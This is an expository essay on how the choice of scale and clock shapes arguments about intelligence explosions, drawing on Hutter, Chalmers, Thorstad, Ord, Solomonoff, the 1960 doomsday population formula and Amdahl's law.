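The returns to research have the same value by every clock, but they depend on the scale for the level of technology, A. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, and someone records the square of the efficiency instead. When efficiency grows by 1 percent, its square grows by about 2 percent, so returns of 1.2 become 2.4. This doesn't make an explosion any more likely, because the returns needed for one also double, from 1 to 2. The threshold of 1 assumes that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, but doubling the square of the efficiency increases their number by only 41 percent.

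Intelligence is harder to measure than efficiency, which has a natural unit because software that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the computing power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that people disagree about what intelligence is, and that even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide what number to give each one. According to the paper, this second problem is much less widely recognised.

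### Rankings, differences and ratios

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into types, including the ordinal, interval and ratio scales that Narens describes. Even when everyone uses the same clock, the type of scale limits what people can say about speed. Each row of the table adds a kind of statement to those allowed in the rows above it.

| Scale | Example | Statement about speed that becomes possible |
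|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | "Company X reached this level six months before company Y" |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | "The score rose twice as much this year as last year" |
| Ratio | Mass | "The quantity doubles every seven months" |

Warming from 10 °C to 20 °C doesn't double the temperature, because the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. With only a ranking of AI systems, nobody could say whether progress was speeding up. But a ranking is enough for some comparisons of speed. If company X took six months to get from the level of one well-known model to the level of another, and company Y took a year, X was on average twice as fast over that stretch, whatever numbers we give the two levels.

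Whether chess programs improve linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used to measure them. Researchers usually rate the programs in Elo points. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that these are essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On this measure, a player with three times another's strength has odds of three to one of beating them. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly in Elo while its strength grows exponentially, by 78 percent a year. Papers that contrast the linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere could just as well call the chess progress exponential.

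Taking logarithms can also turn growth that is faster than exponential into something slower. Suppose a measure A follows

dA/dt = A · ln A

Suppose a measure of intelligence, A, has a growth rate of ln A. This rate rises as A rises, so A grows faster than exponentially. But the logarithm B = ln A follows dB/dt = B, which is ordinary exponential growth, and the logarithm of B grows linearly. The shape of the growth curve therefore depends on the scale used for intelligence, even when the time scale stays the same.

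### Hutter's chess player

A logarithm can't remove a finite-time singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Switching to a scale with an upper limit can remove one, and switching from such a scale to an unbounded one can create one. Hutter (2012) demonstrates this with chess in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. A perfect player is possible in theory, by searching every line of play to its end, though no feasible computer could do this. If the perfect player has an intelligence of I = 1, and the best program at each time t before 1 has I = t, then intelligence measured as 1/(1 − I) grows without limit as t approaches 1, even though I itself never exceeds 1.

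| Time t | Intelligence I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

The middle column rises steadily to 1, and the last column reaches infinity at the same moment. In each row, both numbers describe the same program playing the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5, and perfect play seems a thousand times as intelligent as play at 0.001, not infinitely more intelligent.

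Hutter admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous, and the other scale is useful too. Suppose I is the share of tasks a system gets right. Then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of tasks per failure. An increase from 99 to 99.9 percent hardly changes I, but it makes failures ten times rarer, which matters a great deal to anyone who needs a thousand steps to go right in a row. He also allows that a tiny advantage near the upper limit could decide which of two competing agents survives.

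*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar point about the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. It goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100 percent, but nothing paradoxical happens there. The paper compares this to the horizon of a black hole, where the infinity in the original equations came from the choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's tests perfectly at any length, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion, because they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence don't.

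A scale for intelligence can have an upper limit and still leave a lot of room for improvement. Hutter favours defining general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the mathematical version, an agent's score is its expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. At face value, this upper limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible. But Hutter notes that if humans are near the bottom of the scale, they might effectively experience one anyway, and he isn't certain where humans stand.

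### One history on two AI measures

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been close to linear, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. The table shows how both can be true of the same models. Its figures are invented, except the horizon's seven-month doubling time, which comes from METR's 2025 paper.

| Model | Months since model A | Index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
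| A | 0 | 100 | 15 minutes |
| B | 14 | 110 | 1 hour |
| C | 28 | 120 | 4 hours |
| D | 42 | 130 | 16 hours |

Progress looks steady when plotted on the index but appears to accelerate when plotted as the horizon in hours, where about three-quarters of the total gain comes in the last 14 months. The two measures are fully consistent, because every ten points on the index correspond to a fourfold increase in the horizon. The steep curve isn't evidence of acceleration, since the horizon's growth rate is constant. The straight line doesn't rule out acceleration either, unless a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as a point at the bottom.

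A change in the trend is more informative, but it depends on the same assumption. Suppose the index rises 19 points instead of ten over the next 14 months. Measured by the index, progress would be 1.9 times as fast, the same factor that METR estimated for Anthropic. But if points above 130 were worth half as much as points below it, progress would have slowed slightly.

Comparing companies is one way to check whether a speed-up is real or comes from an uneven scale. If the scale is uneven, every company's progress should seem to speed up as its models pass 130, whenever that happens. A real speed-up at one company begins at a particular time, and companies that pass 130 later need not show it. Several measures built in different ways would also help, as long as they don't all rely on the same benchmarks.

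### The missing knee

An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upward, although charts of exponential growth often seem to show such a knee after a long flat stretch. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a chart of those ten years, it stays below an eighth of the final height until year seven. On a chart of twenty years, it stays below an eighth until year seventeen, and the first decade lies in the bottom thousandth of the chart. The apparent knee has moved by ten years, although the quantity is the same. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

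The writer Kevin Kelly used this against Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity. The knee always appears near the end of the chart, so Kelly argued that the singularity would seem near whenever someone drew the chart.

The objection applies to arguments that rely on how steep an exponential looks. It is weaker against growth whose doubling times shrink, because such a curve bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. A hyperbolic curve also reaches infinity at a date that doesn't depend on where the chart ends. Hutter notes that Kurzweil has also made plots of these kinds, but repeats computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's warning about how the data for them are selected.

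### The proportionality thesis

In his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good claims that each machine can design a better one, but he doesn't specify how much better. Chalmers fills this gap with what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a given percentage increase in a system's intelligence makes it at least that percentage better at designing intelligent systems. If the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its human designers, it can design one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the humans who designed the first.

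The thesis could fail if returns diminish. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10 percent improvement is followed by one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These improvements compound to only about 21 percent, however many machines follow.

Chalmers also concedes that if the argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, each 10 percent increase in the original measure adds the same amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence well enough for the result to count as far above human level.

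That restriction is vague, but part of the argument doesn't need it. Whether the series ever produces a machine better than a given system depends only on how the systems rank. In the series with diminishing returns, no machine ever matches a system 30 percent above the human starting point, and relabelling the scale can't change that.

Chalmers can also make his argument without the word "intelligence". He needs an ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability. Programming is a plausible example, if better programmers can write programs that program even better than they do. The ability must also correlate with something people care about, such as the capacity to do science. This avoids the dispute about what intelligence is, but programming ability still needs a scale before anyone can call one increase proportionate to another.

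### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might approach the human level, but he doubts that its growth would stay fast for long enough. He points out how demanding the usual models are. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

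Thorstad uses world population as a historical warning. A well-known 1960 study extrapolated its hyperbolic growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026, whereas the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Nobody disputes how to count people, so extending a curve can be unsafe even when the scale is perfect.

Thorstad then attacks the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also mixes up intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have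 been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. And without a scale for design ability, the example can't show that the difference was small, since Turing's achievements could equally suggest that it was large.

The objection to relying on a single case is strong, but Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for a limited number of steps, such as the 49 in the example. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports Thorstad mathematically, but its result is an equal problem for sceptics. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the whole future relation between the level of AI and its rate of improvement, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out unless one assumes a particular formula.

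Thorstad also expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, compared with less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and only enormous increases in spending kept chips improving at the usual pace. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept these figures, because models based on returns to research already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. The figures don't show that AI researchers would fail to outpace this difficulty.

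Thorstad's last objection is about the scale used for intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to computing capacity, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which he thinks many readers will find implausible. He also cites a survey in which exponentially more computing power produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. From this he infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

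The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks, because the survey measured both games in Elo points, and a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in strength. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon, published a year after his paper, is an obvious candidate. But he is right to ask people who cite it, or any other scale, to explain why a rise on that scale should bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design AI.

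In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Davidson and a co-author respond to recent criticisms of this kind by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend, and that evidence from machine learning makes even the strong growth assumptions plausible. Chalmers had offered a similar weaker claim in 2010, when he noted that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

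### Anchoring the scale

One remedy is to measure AI by something that already has a unit. Working time is a ratio scale, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour task. That doesn't mean a system that can do the longer task is twice as intelligent as one that can do only the shorter task, because long tasks may be tedious rather than difficult. Another measure is the cost of hiring people to do the same work. But that cost changes with wages, and the price of the work may collapse once machines can do it cheaply, even though the machines are as capable as before.

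The most relevant unit for AI research may be the human researcher. If a company with AI makes as much progress as it would with ten times the staff and no AI, we can say that the AI multiplies its research workforce by ten, without deciding how intelligent the AI is. It is less clear that ten copies of an AI researcher would contribute as much as ten people.

In the online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a co-author imagines copying a talented researcher called Ava. The copies would have no ideas or training beyond Ava's own, but they could retrain, whereas a company that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A critic replies that a few copies might increase output in proportion to their number, but a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots. The number of copies, though easy to count, may therefore overstate how much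 research they can do.

Much recent work, including the models based on returns to research, avoids measuring intelligence. It assumes AI that can do research as well as a person and models only its computational efficiency. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers grows without any of them needing to become more intelligent.

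The paper suggests treating the result as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could, and presumably would, also work on making AI more intelligent. This still leaves the intelligence explosion itself unmodeled. Even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system that is better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Performance might level off on problems without such a check, however much computing power is available.

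Hutter asks whether one program is more intelligent than another if it always gives the same responses but faster. Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. In noughts and crosses, which Hutter also uses as an example, a program that already plays perfectly can become a million times faster without playing any better.

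## The speed explosion argument, timed from inside and from outside

An AI system that designs computers can finish the next design sooner if it runs faster, even if it is no more intelligent. According to the speed explosion argument, faster computers then design still faster ones, and each round takes less calendar time than the last. Chalmers traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and quotes a short version from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Staring at the Singularity* (1996).

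Yudkowsky observes that computing speed doubles every two years. People did the research behind those doublings, so he restates the rule as a doubling every two subjective years of work. Suppose AI systems with the abilities of human researchers take over the work, at first at human speed. After two years, computers are twice as fast, and so are the AI researchers that run on them. They do the next two years of work in one calendar year and the two years after that in six months. The intervals of 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on add up to four years.

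| Doubling | Speed afterwards (human = 1) | Calendar time it takes | Calendar years since the start | Subjective years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months | 3.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 months | 3.75 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 46 days | 3.875 | 10 |
| 6 | 64 | 23 days | 3.938 | 12 |
| 7 | 128 | 11 days | 3.969 | 14 |
| 8 | 256 | 6 days | 3.984 | 16 |
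| 9 | 512 | 3 days | 3.992 | 18 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 hours | 3.996 | 20 |

In subjective time, this is ordinary exponential growth, doubling every two years forever, but in calendar time infinitely many doublings take place before the end of year four. The clock that turned hyperbolic growth into exponential growth in an earlier example looked contrived because no other process ran at its rate, whereas here the AI researchers' thinking does.

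The table assumes that the researchers work at their old speed until each doubling is complete. If they benefit from every small improvement at once, their speed v follows

dv/dt = (ln 2 / 2) · v²

and reaches infinity after about 2.9 years instead of four.

### From calendar years to years of work

The argument depends on replacing "every two years" with "every two subjective years". While people did all the research, calendar time and subjective time passed at the same rate, so past doublings fit both rules equally well. If doublings follow calendar time, researchers who think 1,024 times as fast as people still wait two calendar years for the next one, or 2,048 subjective years.

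The economist Robin Hanson (1996) raised this problem almost immediately, on a mailing list where Yudkowsky had posted the argument. He replied that it would take a more detailed argument to show that computing power doubles every two subjective years, and that computing power is not the same as smartness. Yudkowsky (1998) later said in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He called it implausible as a scenario, because nothing justifies continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AI researchers have exactly the same abilities as human ones. He still thought it established a minimum, since progress would no longer follow the human pace once AI could influence it. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky has since marked the 1996 article as obsolete.

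Solomonoff's own model doesn't contain the four-year series, although later writers often credit him with it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while the community of computer scientists stays the same size. Let c be the size of that community, including AI, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

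dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

In the first equation, money buys AI researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, doubling the size of the community doubles the rate at which computing gets cheaper. The number 0.173 is ln 2 divided by 4, which gives the four-year halving when c = 1.

At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy AI equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half. Solomonoff didn't expect c to become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the equations break down. He thought the weakest point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because each past stage had needed a radically new technology. He still expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold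 within the 11 years.

He mostly describes this growth as an increase in the number of AI researchers, which affects what the researchers would notice. When c = 8, the price of computing halves every six months. If there are eight times as many researchers thinking at human speed, they also experience a halving every six months. If the original number of researchers run eight times as fast, each halving takes them four subjective years, as before. Researchers would therefore see progress accelerate if their numbers grew, but might not if they only became faster.

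### Speed and intelligence

Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. He then combines them by supposing that each machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent.

Without the gain in speed, intelligence would rise by 10 percent every two calendar years and take 98 years to grow a hundredfold. If speed increases too, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level in that time. Good's argument left the timing open, and the increase in speed determines it.

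In the example, speed also grows much faster than intelligence. After 20 generations, the machines are about a million times as fast and 6.7 times as intelligent, and the twentieth generation takes two minutes to produce. The forty-ninth, which completes a hundredfold gain in intelligence, takes less than a quarter of a microsecond, about the time light takes to travel 67 metres. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics prevent the series from continuing for ever. But he thinks it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level in a relatively short time.

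### Inside and outside a virtual world

To compare how a speed explosion would look to those taking part and to those who are not, Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs, perhaps copies of human minds, that live in a simulated world on increasingly powerful computers. He calls these programs insiders and the ordinary people who watch them outsiders.

If the extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their simulated surroundings equally, life inside goes on as before. The insiders could notice the change only by observing the outside world, where everything would seem to slow down, though the people there would seem no less intelligent. At 1,024 times human speed, a sentence that takes an outsider five seconds to say lasts 85 subjective minutes, and a calendar day lasts 2.8 subjective years.

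If computing power grows hyperbolically, the insiders experience an endless future within a finite stretch of calendar time, and they see the outside world gradually come to a halt. Hutter calls this the inverse of a fall into a black hole. A falling traveller reaches the horizon in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant friend waits forever to see them arrive. In the speed explosion, the outsiders wait only four years while the insiders live through endless time. The comparison works only if speed grows without limit, an unusual condition that the traveller's fall does not require.

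Outsiders could at first record events in the virtual world and replay them in slow motion. But at 1,024 times human speed, one day of events takes 2.8 years to watch at a natural pace, so the viewers fall steadily further behind. Hutter expects that their recording equipment would eventually fail to keep up, and that they could then measure only coarse statistical or thermal properties. Insiders might slow down to talk to the outsiders, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information.

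Hutter also gives a more theoretical reason why outsiders would lose track. An advanced society has good reason to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. This is true of the stored data, but not necessarily of everything the society does. A compressed novel looks random until someone runs the program that unpacks it. If the society sends out a design for a better battery, outsiders can build the battery and see how long it lasts.

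Hutter also considers what happens if only the insiders or only their surroundings speed up, rather than both together. If a weather forecaster who receives new measurements every hour becomes ten times as fast, the forecaster has ten subjective hours to think about each set. If the weather and the instruments become ten times as fast instead, ten sets arrive every hour. In Hutter's terms, a faster agent makes better reasoned decisions with less information per unit of its own time, while faster surroundings give it more information but less time to think. He suspects that both benefits have limits, because an agent can extract only so much from a given observation and can process only so much information.

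The computing power could also be used to add inhabitants. A larger society might produce more inventions per calendar year, even if no individual became faster or more intelligent. Hutter compares such a society to an ant colony, which seems more intelligent than a single ant, but he sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make more intelligent decisions. He finds an intelligence explosion implausible without extra computing power, even if algorithms improve. Later estimates of the returns to software research make that judgement less secure.

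### An explosion that nobody observes

From these cases Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone observing it. The insiders speed up with their world, so they experience progress at a normal pace. The outsiders see activity become faster, then incomprehensible. Hutter asks in what sense an explosion has then happened, and compares it to a tree falling in a forest with nobody there to hear it.

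He limits the claim. If intelligence has an upper limit and people are not too far below it, outsiders could understand a slow-motion recording, as long as their equipment could make one. They would also find it hard to miss what he calls an outward explosion, in which the virtual society turns more and more matter into computers. People would then have to compete with that society for resources, and he expects them to lose.

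Chalmers offers a broader objection, though in a different context. He writes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the rest of the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. People outside don't have to follow a chain of reasoning to notice its results. They can also set problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. If an answer arrives a thousand times sooner than expected, they can infer that something has changed inside, even if they can't tell whether the insiders have become faster or more intelligent.

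A better test for insiders would be to keep copies of earlier generations and run them at the current speed, since minds are easy to copy in Hutter's virtual world. If the new minds solve problems that the old ones can't, the new minds are more intelligent, and insiders could detect this even if everything had sped up uniformly.

The insiders might still deny that there had been an explosion, because in Chalmers's example intelligence grows by only 10 percent every two subjective years. Outsiders see the same machines pass every finite level of intelligence in four years. Whether the rise is rapid depends on whose clock is used, but both groups can agree that intelligence has gone far beyond the human level.

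### When growth reaches infinity

The four-year series and the insiders' endless future both require infinite speed at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord works out when growth can do this. Suppose a measure A grows according to dA/dt = f(A). A small increase dA then takes the time dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting value A₀ to infinity gives

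t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f is always positive and the total is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. If the total is infinite, A stays finite at every date. The table applies this test to four growth rules, each starting from A = 10, and gives the time needed for successive squarings.

| Growth rule | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 10,000 | From 10,000 to 100 million | From 10 to infinity |
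|---|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = A | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 | Never |
| dA/dt = A · ln A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Never |
| dA/dt = A · (ln A)² | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| dA/dt = A² | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The first rule gives exponential growth. The second eventually overtakes every exponential but has no singularity, because each squaring of A takes the same amount of time. The third has just one more factor of ln A than the second, which is enough to produce a singularity.

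Models that use only powers of A, such as dA/dt = k·Aʳ, leave out the second rule, so in those models all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord thinks the second rule could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number. This could happen, for example, if they benefit slightly from one another's work. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had preferred the same rule for the same reason. Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

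### Fixed and shrinking generation times

An equation such as dA/dt = f(A) also assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to design, build and train the next system before it can contribute. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because it takes that long to reach the microphone.

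Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times, one for each turn of the cycle, add up to a finite total;
- A grows without limit as the number of generations increases.

The table compares a process that meets only the second condition with one that meets both. Both start at A = 2. In the first process, every generation takes one year and squares A. In the second, each generation adds only 1 to A but takes half as long as the one before.

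| Generations completed | Fixed generation time: years | Fixed generation time: A | Shrinking generation time: years | Shrinking generation time: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 1.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 65,536 | 1.875 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | About 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1.998 | 12 |

With the fixed generation time, A has 309 digits after ten years but remains finite at every later date. With the shrinking generation time, A has only reached 12 shortly before the end of year two, yet it passes every finite number before the year is over. Nobody expects real generations to become arbitrarily short, but the comparison shows that a singularity depends almost entirely on how quickly generation time shrinks, rather than on how much each generation achieves.

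A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough to produce a singularity. In the fixed case, the tenth generation contains 512 doublings, or one every 17 hours, and later generations contain more. The doubling time approaches zero, but there is no singularity because each generation still takes one year.

The generation time must also shrink fast enough. If the generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, only about 12,000 of them fit into a decade, and their total length grows without limit. If they take one year, a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, infinitely many fit into about 1.6 years. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with noticing that this applies to the speed explosion. If every design takes two subjective years, speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on never lead to a singularity, but speeds of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on lead to one after about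 3.3 years, even though they grow more slowly than exponentially.

Ord's result also holds if progress is smooth rather than stepwise, as long as growth has a delay, so that today's rate of change depends on the level A had reached some fixed time T ago. During any period of length T, the rate then depends only on levels from the period before. If those were finite, A can gain only a finite amount, and the same is true of every later period.

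The theorem also fits the earlier results about clocks. The number of generations is also a clock, and no history reaches infinity by that clock, because A is finite after any finite number of generations.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, for practical reasons such as the time it takes to develop new chips. Suppose that no doubling in Yudkowsky's series can take less than a month. The first five doublings are unchanged, and after that speed doubles every month. At the end of year four, the AI researchers are 64 times as fast as people instead of infinitely fast, and before the end of year five they are 262,144 times as fast. The lower limit on generation time removes the singularity, but most people would still call the growth explosive.

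To insiders running at 64 times human speed, a one-month doubling would seem to take more than five years. At 262,144 times human speed, it would seem to take almost 22,000 years. Insiders would complain that progress had nearly stopped, even though outsiders would still see computing speed double every month.

Ord expects a broadly similar sequence for AI research in general. Growth would be faster than exponential while automation reduced the generation time from human to machine speeds. It would then be exponential at the faster rate, and would level off as AI approached some upper limit.

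### Infinite population in November 2026

Human population is a useful test of these conditions because people have already tried to fit a hyperbola to it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, the study behind Thorstad's warning about extrapolation, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate against nature, so that a larger population may grow at a higher rate. Their formula is

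N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. It typically differs from the estimates by only about 7 percent. At τ = 0 it gives an infinite population, at a date that von Foerster and colleagues calculated as 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. They chose Friday 13 November 2026. The choice was partly a joke, since 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020).

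According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the formula gives a plausible-sounding 200,000 people a million years ago, but it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. A formula can evidently fit two thousand years of data very well and still give absurd results when extended far into the past or future.

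According to the formula, the population doubles in about half the time that remains. With 50 years left, the next doubling takes 25 years. With 18 months left, it takes nine months, the length of a pregnancy, so every woman and girl, about half the population, would have to give birth to twins at the same time. The population would then have to double again in four and a half months.

Ord's theorem rules this out without any assumption about family size. The generation time of a human population is roughly the average age of parents when their children are born, say 25 years, and a larger population doesn't make children grow up faster. If the three billion people of 1960 had multiplied fivefold every generation, far faster than they really did, there would have been 15 billion people in 1985, 75 billion in 2010, and 375 billion in 2035. The population in November 2026 would be huge but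 still finite. Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, makes a similar point but says that a population can't more than double in a generation. That limit is too low, since couples with eight surviving children each would exceed it, but any finite limit leads to the same result.

Generation time explains why the singularity was impossible, but the hyperbolic growth ended because couples began to have fewer children than they could feed. Alexander dates the departure from the formula to 1961, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the paper and the doomsday date. The growth rate helps explain the difference. Open Philanthropy reports that it peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, when the formula required only about 1.7 percent. It then fell while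 the required rate rose to 3 percent by 1994, but the lead built up in the 1960s took decades to disappear.

The failure of the population formula is only weak evidence against a speed explosion. Population growth sped up because more children survived, while the generation time stayed roughly constant. In a speed explosion, each generation of designers is faster than the last, so at least the time they spend thinking about the next design keeps getting shorter.

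## The steps that do not speed up with the AI

A faster designer can finish the plans for a new chip sooner, but the factory still needs as long as before to make it. Let W be the number of days of thinking that a new generation requires at human speed, s the factor by which the AI thinks faster than a person, and F the number of days that everything else takes. Then

calendar time per generation = W/s + F

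The table uses 100 days of thinking and 20 fixed days.

| Speed of thinking (human = 1) | Thinking: calendar days | Whole generation: calendar days | Overall speed-up | Whole generation: the AI's subjective days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 4 | 300 |
| 100 | 1 | 21 | 5.7 | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 20.0001 | Just under 6 | 20 million |

However fast the AI thinks, the cycle takes at least 20 days, so the overall speed-up stays below sixfold. Measured by the AI's own clock, the cycle gets longer as the AI speeds up. At 100 times human speed, it lasts 2,100 days, and the fixed steps take 2,000 of them.

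Computer scientists know this ceiling as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl. If thinking originally took a share p of the cycle, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and it can't exceed 1/(1 − p). In the example, p is 5/6. If the fixed steps took only 1 percent of the original cycle, the ceiling would be 100, and at 0.1 percent it would be 1,000. Two forecasters who disagree about such a small remainder can therefore disagree tenfold about how fast the cycle could become.

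Amdahl's law also limits what extra processors can do. Sandberg traces this to the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. One processor needs 1,023 additions to add up 1,024 numbers. With 512 processors, a computer can add all the numbers in pairs at once, then keep adding the results in pairs until it finishes after ten rounds. Extra processors help much less when a computer calculates the paths of three bodies that attract one another, because each step needs the result of the last. Likewise, a thousand copies of an AI can't shorten a chain of experiments if each experiment depends on the previous result.

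The ceiling limits how often a new generation arrives, which in the example is at most 18 times a year instead of three. Each generation could still achieve more, because researchers who think 100 times as fast could use the 20 fixed days for another 2,000 subjective days of thinking. That would help a lot if they had old data to analyse, and much less if they could only guess until the next result came in.

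### An AI's own clock

To use the formula, we need to know how fast an AI thinks. A common argument compares the brain with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while the connections between nerve cells typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. By this argument, an AI would think at least ten million times as fast as a person.

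*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why clock speed is misleading, using the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that the H100 had already superseded when the article was written. The A100 ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Language models work mainly by multiplying large tables of numbers, and each multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds, or 141,000 ticks, if it is to make good use of the chip. A typical model does about 200 of these multiplications, one after another, to produce a single token (a word or part of a word). This takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks, so the model produces about 50 tokens a second.

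The chip can serve many users during the 20 milliseconds it takes to produce a token for one. If it answers 1,000 requests at once, it produces 50,000 tokens a second, but each user still receives only 50. A large total like this comes from running many AI workers at once, so it isn't evidence that any one of them thinks quickly.

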